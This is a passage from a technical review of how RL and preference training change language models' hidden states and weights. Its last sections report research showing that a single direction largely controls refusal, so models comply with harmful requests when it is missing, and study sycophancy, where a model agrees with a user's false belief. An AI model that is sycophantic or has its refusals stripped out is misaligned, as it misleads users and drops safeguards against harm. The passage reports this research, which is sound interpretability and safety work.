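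Pass@k scores need some caution at high k, though. Competition benchmarks like this one have only a few dozen problems, so one problem gained or lost moves the score by two or three percentage points. With N = 512, a single correct response gives a pass@256 of 50% on that problem. The check also covers only the final answer. A model that guesses the right number 1% of the time with no valid reasoning has a 92% chance of doing so at least once in 256 attempts. Part of the decline could therefore come from fewer lucky guesses, which would not be much of a loss.

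### Does contraction reduce exploration?

Li and colleagues write that their result suggests a higher effective rank "facilitates better search". The evidence for this is thin. Effective rank and pass@256 both fell during one training run, but any two quantities that training steadily lowers would fall together. The two were also measured on different texts. Effective rank describes how a model distinguishes web passages, while exploration is about how much its attempts at one mathematics problem differ. The DPO results already show that effective rank and exploration do not always change together.

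The usual objective for RLVR doesn't require a loss of exploration either. If the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, the ideal policy under a KL penalty makes every correct response e^(1/β) times more probable relative to every incorrect one. A model that solves a problem with probability q would then solve it with probability

q e^(1/β) / (1 − q + q e^(1/β))

This is never lower than q, so pass@k would not fall on any problem at any k. With β = 0.1, the model would go from solving a problem once in 1,000 attempts to solving it 96% of the time.

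Actual training falls short of this because the model learns only from the responses it samples. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for RLVR, samples several responses to each prompt and scores each one by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. With ten responses per prompt, a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has about a 1% chance of producing a correct one. If all ten fail, their rewards all equal the average, and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Its behaviour on that prompt still changes, because training on easier prompts alters the same weights.

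Slocum and colleagues give an example of how this could do harm. Suppose 60% of preferred solutions use classical geometry and 40% use coordinates. By their formula, training with β = 0.1 would raise the share of classical solutions to about 98%. On a problem that needs coordinates, the model would waste nearly all its attempts. Their example is about preference training, but a model that learns from verified answers could also drop an approach that rarely succeeds on the problems the model usually solves. This explanation of the AMC-23 result doesn't involve the dimensionality of hidden states.

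Developers can apparently avoid the loss by intervening only on the model's outputs. *Targeted Exploration via Unified Entropy Control for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that controlling the entropy of those outputs during training improves both pass@1 and pass@k over standard reinforcement learning.

### Changing the spread during training

Experiments that deliberately change the spread of hidden states come closer to testing cause. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-Space Exploration and Exploitation in RLVR for LLM Reasoning*, used effective rank as part of the training signal. They calculated it from the hidden states along a single response and treated it as a measure of exploration. They treated its rate of change as the response grew longer, which they call velocity, as a measure of how well the model exploits what it has found. The two measures had almost no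 correlation. Huang and colleagues conclude that the supposed trade-off between exploration and exploitation is largely an artefact of measuring individual tokens.

Their method, VERL, adds a bonus based on both quantities to the usual reward. It weights the two quantities according to the acceleration, the rate at which velocity changes. Accuracy improved across several base models and algorithms, by up to 21.4 percentage points on a set of Chinese university entrance exam questions. *Beyond the Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off*, a 2025 version of the same work, also reports improvements in pass@1 and pass@k.

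In that version, effective rank across the whole dataset of responses rose as GRPO improved a model's validation score, which seems to contradict the Tülu run. But these hidden states came from the model's own solutions to mathematics problems, not from fixed web passages. RLVR might make a model's representations of its own solutions more varied while narrowing its representations of ordinary text. Effective rank may also rise because responses get longer, at least when it is measured within single responses, since the hidden states of a response with T tokens can't span more than T directions.

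VERL's bonus combines effective rank with its rate of change, so its success doesn't show that a higher effective rank improves exploration. A cleaner test would reward effective rank alone and compare the result with a run that penalises it. *ReLaX* (2025) has a similar aim but uses a different measure. It approximates the step from one token's hidden state to the next with a linear map and encourages variety in the sizes of that map's eigenvalues. Those eigenvalues describe how patterns grow or fade along a response, so they can't be compared with the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix.

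Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Makes Might*, tried the opposite intervention, pulling hidden states together. They trained Qwen3 models on about 17,400 mathematics problems with DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, and sampled ten responses per problem. The last-layer hidden states just before the final answer already had an average cosine similarity of about 0.84 across correct responses to the same problem. Their method, Hidden-Align, adds a small term to the loss that pushes this similarity towards 1.

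Average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose from 52.0% to 58.2% for the 4-billion-parameter model, and by 3.8 and 5.4 percentage points for a smaller and a larger model. Pass@k was also higher at most values of k up to 32 on six competition benchmarks, especially the harder ones. These results suggest that contraction does not reduce exploration in general, because performance at larger k should then have fallen.

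Wang, Yuan and colleagues then compared several ways of moving the hidden states, using four of the benchmarks:

- With no extra term, accuracy was 41.7%.
- Pulling correct responses together raised it to 49.7%.
- Pulling all responses together, correct or not, gave 42.6%.
- Pushing all responses apart gave 45.3%.
- Pushing only the incorrect ones apart gave 44.4%.

Both contraction and expansion helped. The results depended more on which responses moved, and where, than on the direction of the change. For example, aligning the correct responses at their final token instead of just before the answer gave 41.0%, slightly worse than no extra term.

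The experiment does not rule out Li and colleagues' claim. It tested only up to k = 32, while the decline on AMC-23 appeared at k = 256, and it sampled at a low temperature, which keeps responses similar. The table of alternatives has no error bars, and each figure comes from the best checkpoint of its run. Wang, Yuan and colleagues also argue that aligning the responses at a single position leaves the earlier reasoning free to vary. Hidden states in that earlier reasoning had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4, so an intervention that contracted the representations throughout a response might do more harm.

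In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) recovered over 99% of the gains from reinforcement learning using only the leading singular direction of each weight update. Such an update can either spread hidden states out or concentrate them, so this result doesn't show whether reinforcement learning raises or lowers the dimensionality of representations.

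### Missing measurements of classical RLHF

Few studies appear to have directly measured effective rank under classical RLHF. The Tülu run has no classical RLHF stage. Huang and colleagues applied VERL to PPO (proximal policy optimization), the algorithm traditionally used for RLHF, but the task was mathematical reasoning with verifiable rewards. Comparisons of base models with their instruct versions often include the effects of RLHF, but can't separate them from those of other training stages.

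DPO is a poor substitute for classical RLHF when studying changes in dimensionality. Both learn from human preferences, but classical RLHF also samples fresh responses and reinforces the ones that score well, as RLVR does. In the Tülu run, effective rank rose under DPO and fell under RLVR, so the available evidence doesn't show whether it would rise or fall under classical RLHF. It should rise if learning from preferences caused the expansion under DPO, and fall if reinforcing the model's own samples caused the contraction under RLVR.

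The contraction under RLVR might also come from narrower data or the model's earlier training, because RLVR used only tasks with checkable answers and came after DPO. Researchers could remove much of this uncertainty by running PPO from the Tülu SFT checkpoint, using the same prompts as DPO and a reward model fitted to DPO's preference pairs. They could then compare the effective rank of the PPO and DPO models on both web passages and the models' own responses.

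## The rank and size of the weight changes

Hidden states change during training because the weights change, and the weights are easier to compare, since anyone can download two checkpoints of an open model and subtract one from the other. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, did this for ten models trained with seven methods, including PPO, GRPO and DPO, which they count as reinforcement learning. Training left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged. In Tülu 3 8B, DPO left 81% unchanged. SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

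The changes were spread across the layers. A similar proportion of weights changed in almost every matrix, except for the small sets of weights that normalise the hidden states, which barely changed. The rank of the update matrices was over 99% of the maximum. A matrix with few non-zero entries can still act along every direction. For example, adding a multiple of the identity to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix changes only 0.02% of its entries, but the update has full rank.

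Preference training and RL look like small changes when measured by the number of weights they alter, but as large as possible when measured by rank. Both measures are less informative than they seem.

### Why the rank is nearly always full

Algebraic rank is as unhelpful for weight updates as it is for hidden states. A matrix whose rows are all multiples of one row has rank 1, but adding an independent random number of around a billionth to each entry almost certainly gives it full rank. Real updates always contain such noise, from the random choice of training examples and from rounding.

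Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, a study of how post-training changes weight matrices, give an example of how misleading this can be. In one matrix of OLMo-2 7B, the rank appeared to rise by 1,439 because about 1,400 tiny singular values had crossed the computer's threshold for zero. With a threshold of 0.001, no matrix changed by more than 87. They therefore rely on measures such as stable rank. Two of the updates they measured are also in Mukherjee and colleagues' study:

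| Update | Share of full rank (Mukherjee and colleagues) | Stable rank (Qi, Tang and Zhu) |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus-2 7B, trained with PRIME | 99.5% | 10.8 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, trained with GRPO | 99.4% | 18.3 |

A stable rank of 10.8 means that the strongest direction holds roughly 9% of the update's squared size. If the update were spread evenly over thousands of directions, each would hold well under 0.1%. So these updates are much more concentrated than their algebraic rank suggests. They could still have far more than 11 or 18 directions, because the rest of each update could be spread over thousands of weak ones.

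### Unchanged weights and rounding

The count of unchanged weights depends heavily on how precisely the computer stores them. Most open models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. Near 0.01, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00006 apart, so a stored weight changes only if training moves it by at least about 0.00003. Near 0.1, the threshold is eight times higher. Training software usually keeps a second copy of the weights in a 32-bit format, where small steps can add up, and rounds that copy to bfloat16 to run the model.

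Steps in RL are often too small to change a weight's stored value after rounding. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that with Adam, the usual optimiser, the size of a step depends mainly on the learning rate and on how the gradient varies over time, not on the gradient's size. With a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, a weight near 0.01 needs about ten full-sized steps in the same direction before its stored value changes.

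*SparseRL-Sync* (2026) measured this effect in a GRPO run on Qwen3-30B by comparing the weights just before and after individual updates. In the 32-bit copy, only 0.54% of the weights stayed the same. After conversion to FP16, a 16-bit format slightly more precise than bfloat16, 97.6% appeared unchanged, and after conversion to 8-bit numbers, 99.9% did. Most of the apparent sparsity in a single update therefore comes from rounding, although more of these small changes would add up and become visible over a whole run.

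The measured share of unchanged weights also depends on the tolerance. Mukherjee and colleagues treat two weights as equal if they differ by no more than 10⁻⁵. For weights smaller than about 0.002, neighbouring bfloat16 values are closer together than that, so the method can miss a real change in the stored value. Lowering the tolerance to 10⁻⁸ reduced the unchanged share from 80.8% to 52.5% for a model trained with PPO, and from 96.0% to 71.8% for one trained with the preference method KTO. For Tülu 3 8B, the share fell only from 81.4% to 76.0%.

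Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, avoid the problem with a relative tolerance. They count a weight as unchanged only if

|ŵ − w| ≤ 10⁻³ · max(|w|, |ŵ|)

which for bfloat16 is the same as requiring identical stored values. By this count, RL left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged and SFT left 0.6% to 19%. One model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, shows how much the rule matters. Zhu and colleagues found 54% of its weights unchanged, while Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, who used the 10⁻⁵ tolerance, found 77%.

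The difference between RL and SFT remains under the stricter count, but it may not come from the training method. In Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments, SFT on correct solutions the model had written left 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on responses unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. They conclude that the main cause is how closely the training text matches what the model already writes, since a model needs little adjustment to produce text it already assigns high probability. The KL penalty made almost no difference, as a GRPO run with it left 69.8% of the weights unchanged and one without it left 68.8%.

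Their explanation is plausible, but several of these comparisons use public checkpoints, which also differ in learning rate and length of training. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate in RL, most of the sparsity disappeared. A fair comparison of SFT and RL would therefore have to match the learning rate as well as the data.

Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated two training runs with every weight frozen except those that had changed the first time. The new models scored slightly higher than the originals, so training the frozen weights wasn't necessary. They report that 94.0% of the weights matched the original run for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME, but much of this agreement is automatic, because the frozen weights had hardly moved in the original run either. All the weights matched to within 10⁻⁴, but that tolerance may be too loose, since the learning rate was only 5 × 10⁻⁷ and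 most weights may have moved by less than 10⁻⁴ in total.

### RLVR and the principal directions

Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding makes RL updates look sparse but doesn't determine where the visible changes occur. They compared five RLVR models trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with different data and algorithms. They measured the overlap between two runs as the number of weights that changed in both divided by the number that changed in either. In one middle layer, the overlap was about 0.58, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The changes formed stripes along particular rows and columns.

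They explain the pattern with what they call the Three-Gate Theory. RL keeps each step's KL divergence small, the shape of the pretrained model then steers the step, and rounding hides the smallest changes. The first part has a short derivation. For a small step Δ, the KL divergence between the old and new models is about ½ΔᵀFΔ, where the matrix F describes how sensitive the outputs are to each direction in weight space. If the divergence is at most K, and the sensitivity is at least μ in every direction the step uses, then

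‖Δ‖ ≤ √(2K/μ)

A small step can't change a weight matrix's singular values much, because none of them can move by more than the largest singular value of ΔW. It can't rotate the leading singular directions much either. If γ is the gap between the k-th and (k+1)-th singular values, the angle θ between the old and new sets of k leading directions satisfies

sin θ ≤ ‖ΔW‖₂ / γ

These bounds would hold for any small update, including one from SFT. They also apply to single steps, and a run has thousands.

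In the models that Zhu and colleagues measured, RLVR hardly rotated the principal directions (those with the largest singular values) and barely changed the singular values. SFT changed both much more. They also found the same small changes after preference training with DPO and SimPO.

This contrast may partly reflect the size of the updates. One of their main examples is Klear-Reasoner 8B. Qi, Tang and Zhu found that SFT changed its weights by 29% of their overall size, while the RL stage that followed changed them by 0.2%. Across the models they measured, SFT changed the weights by 0.6% to 29%, and later preference training or RL changed them by 0.03% to 0.7%. A better test would compare SFT and RL updates of equal size.

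Zhu and colleagues also report that RLVR avoids changing "principal weights", the entries that are largest when a matrix is rebuilt from only its leading singular directions. Visible changes fell on these entries less often than expected by chance. Rounding could produce the same pattern, because bfloat16 hides more of the changes to large weights, and entries that are large in the rebuilt matrix tend to be large in the original too. The avoidance was stronger when they left out principal weights that were small in the original matrix, which rounding would also produce.

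Their causal experiments have a similar weakness. When they rotated a layer's weights without changing the model's function, the changes no longer fell in the usual places. This supports the idea that the pretrained weights influence where the updates fall, but the rotation also altered which entries were large and which were small. In another experiment, training only the principal half of the weights made slower progress than any other option they tried, while training about 70% of the weights, chosen to favour small and non-principal ones, closely followed full training. Rounding could also contribute here, because a change too small to alter the bfloat16 weights has no effect on the model's output. Repeating these experiments entirely in 32-bit numbers would help show how much of these results is due to rounding.

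### Rescaling, rotation and routing

Qi, Tang and Zhu ask a more direct question: which parts of an update does the trained model need? They start from the singular value decomposition of a pretrained weight matrix,

W₀ = UΣVᵀ

The matrix maps each input direction v_i to an output direction u_i and stretches it by the singular value σ_i. The update can be written in the same directions as

P = UᵀΔW V

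Each entry p_ij is the strength with which the update maps input direction v_j to output direction u_i. The update then splits into three parts:

ΔW_diag = U diag(P) Vᵀ

ΔW_off = U (P − diag(P)) Vᵀ

ΔW_null = ΔW − U P Vᵀ

The diagonal part, which the paper calls reshaping, strengthens or weakens the existing links between input and output directions. The off-diagonal part, rotation, links input directions to different output directions. The remainder, routing, uses directions outside those the pretrained matrix connects. The three parts are perpendicular, so their squared sizes add up to the squared size of the whole update. Square matrices have no routing part because U and V already cover every direction.

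They applied this to 12 families of training runs, covering models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The singular values hardly changed. The cosine similarity between each matrix's list of singular values before training and its list after training was above 0.9999 on average in every training step they examined. This is a lenient test, since doubling every singular value would give a similarity of exactly 1, and the largest values dominate the result. A stricter test divides the biggest change in any singular value by the largest singular value. This ratio was at most 0.03% on average for preference training and RL after SFT, but reached 8.6% for SFT.

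The stable rank of the weight matrices also barely changed, even when the update had a higher stable rank than the matrix it was added to. SFT on Xiaomi's MiMo-7B produced updates with an average stable rank of 382, but the stable rank of the matrices themselves rose only from 178.5 to 184.3. This 3.2% rise was the largest of all.

To see which parts of the weight change mattered, Qi, Tang and Zhu added them back to the starting weights separately and tested the resulting models on five mathematics benchmarks. In 24 of the 25 cases where training had raised the average score by at least one point, leaving out the rescaling part lowered the score by at most 4.3 points. MiMo-7B, for example, scored 9.6% before SFT, 65.6% after it, and 66.8% when the rescaling part was left out.

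The exception was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its much larger R1. Without rescaling, its score fell from 49.2% to 28.9%, below the 31.3% it had before training. The model kept reconsidering its answers without finishing, and it wrote "Wait" an average of 172 times per answer, up from 46.

The figure of 24 out of 25 overstates the evidence, though. In seven of the 25 cases, training had raised the score by less than 4.3 points, so a model that lost its entire gain would still have passed. Rescaling also made up at most about 1% of the update's squared size in all but two of the SFT cases, and even less in most of the RL cases, so removing it usually changed the update very little. A small share is expected, because for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix only one in 4,096 entries of P lies on the diagonal, and a random update would put about 0.02% of its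 squared size there.

Only two cases had enough rescaling to usefully compare removing it with removing a random part of the same size. In Klear-Reasoner's SFT stage, removing the rescaling lowered the score by 4.3 points, and removing a random part lowered it by 15.2. In the model trained on R1's outputs, removing the rescaling lowered the score by 20.3 points, and removing a random part lowered it by 5.0.

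Qi, Tang and Zhu point out that the split between rotation and routing also follows mostly from the shapes of the matrices. In Llama 3 8B, an update in a random direction would put about 52% of its squared size into routing, averaged over the seven types of matrix. They measured 50% for SFT and 51% for PPO, so these shares don't show that training favours new routes over old ones.

In the tests, either rotation or routing alone often recovered most of the gain from RL, but recovering the gain from SFT sometimes required both. For example, the SFT stage raised Klear-Reasoner's score from 21.2% to 60.4%. With either part alone, the model scored under 10%, worse than before training, but with both it scored 56.1%.

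Qi, Tang and Zhu's comparison of SFT and RL should probably be set aside, because they may have measured the updates from the wrong starting model. They trained the same 14-billion-parameter model both ways, with controlled data and compute, and found nearly identical updates, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 between their rotation parts. They concluded that the choice between SFT and RL has almost no effect on the direction of an update. They measured both updates from Qwen3-14B, but Zhu and colleagues list the starting point as Qwen3-14B-Base and found that 68% of the RL model's weights were identical to the base model's. If both runs started from the base model, both measured updates include the large difference between Qwen's two releases, which would make them look alike whatever the training did. The same doubt applies to two of the 25 test cases.

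For alignment training, the larger limitation is the choice of tests, because mathematics scores don't measure whether a model became more helpful, more polite or more likely to refuse a harmful request. Among the models trained on preferences for general conversation, DPO lowered one model's mathematics score and raised another's by 2.7 points, and PPO raised a third's by 1.1. The study's only evidence about which part of an alignment update matters comes from those small gains.

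### Fixed singular values, changing hidden states

It would be easy to conclude that if a weight matrix keeps its singular values, the hidden states it produces keep their dimensionality. A two-dimensional example shows why this is wrong. Take the weight matrix W and inputs with covariance C:

W = diag(2, 1) and C = diag(4, 1)

The outputs have covariance WCWᵀ, with eigenvalues 2² × 4 = 16 and 1² × 1 = 1, so their effective rank is about 1.25. Now suppose training changes the matrix so that it stretches the first input direction by 1 and the second by 2. Its singular values are still 2 and 1, but the output eigenvalues are now 1² × 4 = 4 and 2² × 1 = 4, and the effective rank is 2.

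A weight matrix's effect on the hidden states depends on how the directions it amplifies most line up with the directions in which its input varies most. The contraction of hidden states under RLVR and their expansion under DPO are therefore both compatible with nearly constant singular values. Small rotations in dozens of layers could add up to either change.

The example also shows that the rescaling part of an update is not the same thing as a change in singular values. The swap removes both of the old links, so P has −2 and −1 on its diagonal, although the singular values haven't changed. If we leave out that part and keep only the rotation, the matrix becomes

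[ 2 2 ; 1 1 ]

with one row on each side of the semicolon. This matrix has rank 1, so it merges two directions that both W and the trained matrix keep apart. Something similar might explain why removing the rescaling part damaged the model trained on R1's outputs. Its update was large, at 19% of the size of the weights, and in a large rotation the diagonal part is needed to cancel the old links.

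### How few parameters are enough

The studies above measure the updates that training actually produced. Another line of research asks how small an update could be and still teach the task. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied an earlier method for this to language models. They held a model's D original weights θ₀ fixed and trained only a short list of d numbers, z, which a fixed random projection M spreads over all the weights:

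θ = θ₀ + Mz

The parameter-space intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that reaches a set share, usually 90%, of full fine-tuning's performance. For RoBERTa-Large, which has hundreds of millions of weights, training about 200 numbers was enough for MRPC, a task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. BERT-Base needed about 1,600. The intrinsic dimension fell steadily during pretraining and was generally lower for larger models.

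The 90% threshold is easier to reach than it sounds. If full fine-tuning reaches 85% accuracy on a yes-or-no question, the target is 76.5%, only about three-quarters of the way from chance to 85%. However, the method gives only an upper bound on the number of parameters needed, because well-chosen directions might need fewer than random ones. Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret this number as the length of the shortest description of a task, given the pretrained model. This is close to the shortest-program measure of superficiality that Vergara-Browne and colleagues later proposed.

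Their work helped to motivate LoRA, now one of the most common ways to fine-tune a model cheaply. LoRA freezes an m × n weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B with r columns and A with r rows:

W′ = W + BA

The update BA can't have a rank above r. With r = 8, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix needs 65,536 trained numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

The parameter-space intrinsic dimension depends on the training data as well as the model, so teaching the same model the same skill can appear to require a small or a large change. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3 4B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and varied only the style of the solutions. For each style, they looked for the smallest LoRA that reached the same accuracy on the training problems. Solutions written as computer programs needed 1.5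 million parameters, and short explanations needed 3.9 million. Adding two irrelevant steps to each short explanation raised this to 533 million. Solutions that gave only the answer needed over 5 billion, which is more than the model itself has, because LoRA at full rank trains two large matrices for each original one.

### Thirteen parameters

Even the smallest ordinary LoRA trains millions of parameters in a large model. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced this with a method called TinyLoRA:

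W′ = W + UΣ ( Σ_i v_i P_i ) Vᵀ

Here U, V and the first Σ come from the leading singular directions of W, and the P_i are fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the numbers v_i, which many weight matrices can share.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on GSM8K with 13 trainable parameters, reached 91% accuracy with RL and 83% with SFT. With 120 parameters, it reached 95% with RL but only 84% with SFT.

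How impressive this is depends on the model's score before training, and the paper reports two different scores. The score in the text is 76%, which would mean that training 13 parameters raised it by 15 points. A table of results from a second set of experiments lists it as 88.2%, which would mean that the gain was about 3 points and that SFT made the model worse. Different prompts or test settings might explain the gap. The 76% may also be a mistake, because the table lists the same score for the smaller 3-billion-parameter model.

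The second set of experiments provides better evidence. Morris and colleagues trained the same model on harder problems and tested it on six benchmarks. Its average score rose from 40.3% to 50.1% when they trained 13 parameters, to 53.2% when they trained 196, and to 55.2% when they trained all of them. Training 13 parameters therefore gave about two-thirds of the full gain, and training 196 gave 87%.

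The number of parameters needed depends heavily on the base model. Qwen models needed roughly a tenth as many as Llama models for the same performance, and Llama barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. If so, the 13 parameters worked in part by making the model use solutions it had already partly learned.

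The thirteen parameters could not have stored much mathematics. At 16 bits each, they hold 208 bits in total, far too few for the answers to GSM8K's 7,500 training problems. Morris and colleagues propose that the model already had the necessary knowledge and that training changed only its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. This is a reasonable guess, but they didn't test it by, say, prompting the untrained model to write solutions of the same length.

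### Why RL might need less than SFT

Morris and colleagues explain the gap between RL and SFT in terms of information. When a model samples k responses to a problem and learns only whether each is right, the rewards contain at most k bits. The responses contain many more bits, but they come from the model itself and carry no information about the task without the rewards. In SFT, the model has to fit every token of someone else's solution, including wording that doesn't affect whether the answer is right, and a small update may not have room for all of it.

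In the study by Prasad and colleagues, a typical worked solution carried about 230 bits for Gemma-3 4B, assuming they used natural logarithms, while right-or-wrong rewards for four sampled responses carry at most 4 bits. But this difference doesn't imply that 13 parameters would be enough, because over three passes through GSM8K with four samples per problem, the rewards could contain up to 90,000 bits, hundreds of times what the parameters can hold.

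A later result suggests that the amount of information isn't the main obstacle. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) first trained a teacher model with RL. They then trained a student model with TinyLoRA on responses it had generated itself, using the teacher's evaluation of every token, which gives much more information than a single reward. On mathematics, the student earned rewards about 10% higher than a TinyLoRA model trained directly with RL for the same number of steps. A model can therefore learn from detailed supervision through tiny updates, at least when it is trained on its own text.

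This fits Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that SFT changes few weights when the model wrote the training text. SFT may need larger updates mostly because its examples are unlike what the model would write. Training TinyLoRA with ordinary SFT on the model's own correct solutions would test this. If it did as well as RL, the difference in update size would come from the data rather than the rewards.

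Zhu, Alur and Kang also found that tiny updates work outside mathematics. Their student models kept 84% to 97% of the teachers' accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and writing database queries. These percentages include the accuracy the model had before training, so the share of the improvement that the students kept would be lower.

### Full-rank updates and tiny sufficient ones

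Training can produce a full-rank update even when an update with only 13 parameters would be enough. The rank describes the change that training made, while the parameter count describes how hard it is to find a good model nearby. In three dimensions, a random line almost always crosses a given plane but almost always misses a given line. Similarly, if the models that solve a task form a large enough set in weight space, a search along a few random directions will usually find one. Ordinary training, by contrast, adjusts every weight that has a gradient, and the loss doesn't favor using few directions.

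Much of a weight update can be unnecessary. Cai and colleagues found that the leading singular direction of each RL update was enough to recover nearly all of the gains. Qi, Tang and Zhu could often keep most of an RL gain using either rotation or routing alone. Wu and colleagues found that independent RL runs that improved the same skill in the same model produced almost perpendicular updates. This is consistent with the overlap that Zhu and colleagues found, because two updates can change many of the same weights and still be perpendicular if they change them in unrelated ways.

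Similarly, RLVR doesn't need to avoid the principal directions, even if it tends to when unrestricted. TinyLoRA works well with RL, although it can change only the links between each matrix's leading singular directions (two of them in the main experiments). Zhu and colleagues' results are consistent with this. In their RL experiments, PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that starts from the principal directions, did about as well as ordinary LoRA at low learning rates, though it often collapsed at higher ones.

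The updates from preference training and RL are shallow in the sense that they are small compared with the weights, but they aren't clearly limited to a few directions. Their stable ranks run from about 10 to 90 per matrix, and they also include many weaker directions. Neither size nor stable rank measures how much the model's behaviour changed.

If a tiny update is enough to produce the trained behaviour, that is stronger evidence that the pretrained model was already close to it. This supports the elicitation view for the tasks that researchers have tested. But the change inside the model isn't necessarily small or local. TinyLoRA's 13 parameters can change all 196 weight matrices of the kind it adjusts in Qwen2.5-7B, across all the model's layers. A tiny update also doesn't show how easily further training could remove the behaviour.

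These experiments also used tasks with checkable answers, and human preferences may be different. Learning preferences about tone or length might take very few parameters, while learning which of thousands of requests to refuse might take many more. Researchers could test this by training models with TinyLoRA against a reward model fitted to human preferences and measuring how many parameters it takes to match full RLHF, separately for helpfulness and for refusals. They would need to compare models of the same size, because Morris and colleagues found that larger models need fewer parameters to reach 95% of their full performance. By this measure, the same alignment training could count as deep in a small model and shallow in a large one.

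## Subspaces that carry particular trained behaviours

Effective rank describes a whole set of hidden states, but a trained behaviour such as refusing harmful requests may account for only a tiny part of their variance. If the hidden states vary equally along 100 directions and safety training adds one more direction with 0.1% of the total variance, the effective rank rises from 100 to about 100.3 and the participation ratio from 100 to about 100.2. Choosing a different set of texts would probably change both numbers by more than that.

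The new direction can still determine what the model writes. Say the total variance is 10,000, so the new direction's share is 10. If half the prompts are harmful, training could produce this variance by putting the final hidden states of harmful prompts at +3.16 along the direction and those of harmless prompts at −3.16. Suppose the output vectors for "Sorry" and "Sure" differ by one unit, exactly along this direction. Choosing between the two words, the model would open with "Sorry" 96% of the time on harmful prompts and 4% of the time on harmless ones.

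The variance also depends on what share of the texts are harmful requests. If only one in 1,000 is, the same separation gives a variance of about 0.04, or 0.0004% of the total. Li and colleagues measured the Tülu model on web passages, which rarely contain such requests, so the rises and falls they found in effective rank are weak evidence about refusal. To study a particular behaviour, researchers have to find the directions that carry it.

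### Refusal directions

Arditi and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known result of this kind. *Turning the Spell Around* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as showing that a single direction in the hidden states of many open chat models largely controls refusal. Models complied with harmful requests when the signal along this direction was missing and refused even harmless ones when it was strong.

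Abu Shairah and colleagues used the finding to strengthen refusal without further training. They made a rank-one change to each weight matrix that writes to the hidden states, so that its output shifted slightly towards refusal. Yi-6B-Chat then refused 99.5% of harmful requests, up from 81.3%, and Qwen2.5-7B refused all of them, up from 95.8%. Scores on six standard benchmarks mostly changed by less than two points. The side effects were larger in the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which answered 91.4% of harmless requests, down from 98.6%.

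Later work found that describing refusal with one direction is a simplification. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a search for cones in which every direction controls refusal. A cone is the set of directions formed by adding a few perpendicular directions in any non-negative proportions. The search found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. This shows that several perpendicular directions can each control refusal, but not that a model normally uses all of them.

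*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. Pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were almost perpendicular. Yet steering a model along any of them had much the same effect: the model refused more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. According to the paper, the categories share a core, while features specific to each category affect the style of the refusal.

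A simple model shows how both results can hold. Suppose each of the 11 directions is an equal mix of a shared direction and one of its own, and these 12 components are all perpendicular to each other. Any two of the 11 directions then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and pushing a hidden state along any one of them also moves it 71% as far along the shared direction. The 11 directions span 11 dimensions, but their effective rank is only about 5.7 and their participation ratio about 3.1 (both without centring). Refusal could therefore reasonably count as having one, three, six or eleven dimensions, depending on the measure.

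Models also seem to encode whether a request is harmful independently of whether they refuse it, according to work by Zheng and colleagues that Abu Shairah and colleagues cite. A model that complies with a harmful request may therefore still represent it as harmful in its hidden states.

### Estimating a behaviour's subspace

In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied two trained behaviours other than refusal in 23 models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. (They are a different group from the one that developed Hidden-Align.) The behaviours were repetition, where a model gets stuck in a loop, and sycophancy, where it agrees with a user's stated belief even if the belief is false.

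They start from the activations of feed-forward neurons, the numbers that each feed-forward network computes just before writing its result to the hidden state. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 of these neurons. For each response, they average each neuron's activation over the relevant passage, such as the repeated phrase or the sentence that agrees with the user.

Next, they train a classifier to detect the behaviour from these averages. A penalty sets almost all of the classifier's weights to zero, and they keep the neurons whose weights are positive. This left 20 to 61 neurons per model for repetition and 42 to 101 for sycophancy. Finally, they compute the covariance matrix of the selected neurons and keep the leading eigenvectors that together account for 90% of the variance. These eigenvectors span the behaviour's subspace, which had 17 dimensions on average for repetition and 9 for sycophancy.

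The dimension depends on which property of each neuron is measured. Using the size of a neuron's contribution to its layer's output instead of the neuron's activation raised the average dimension for sycophancy from 9 to 25.

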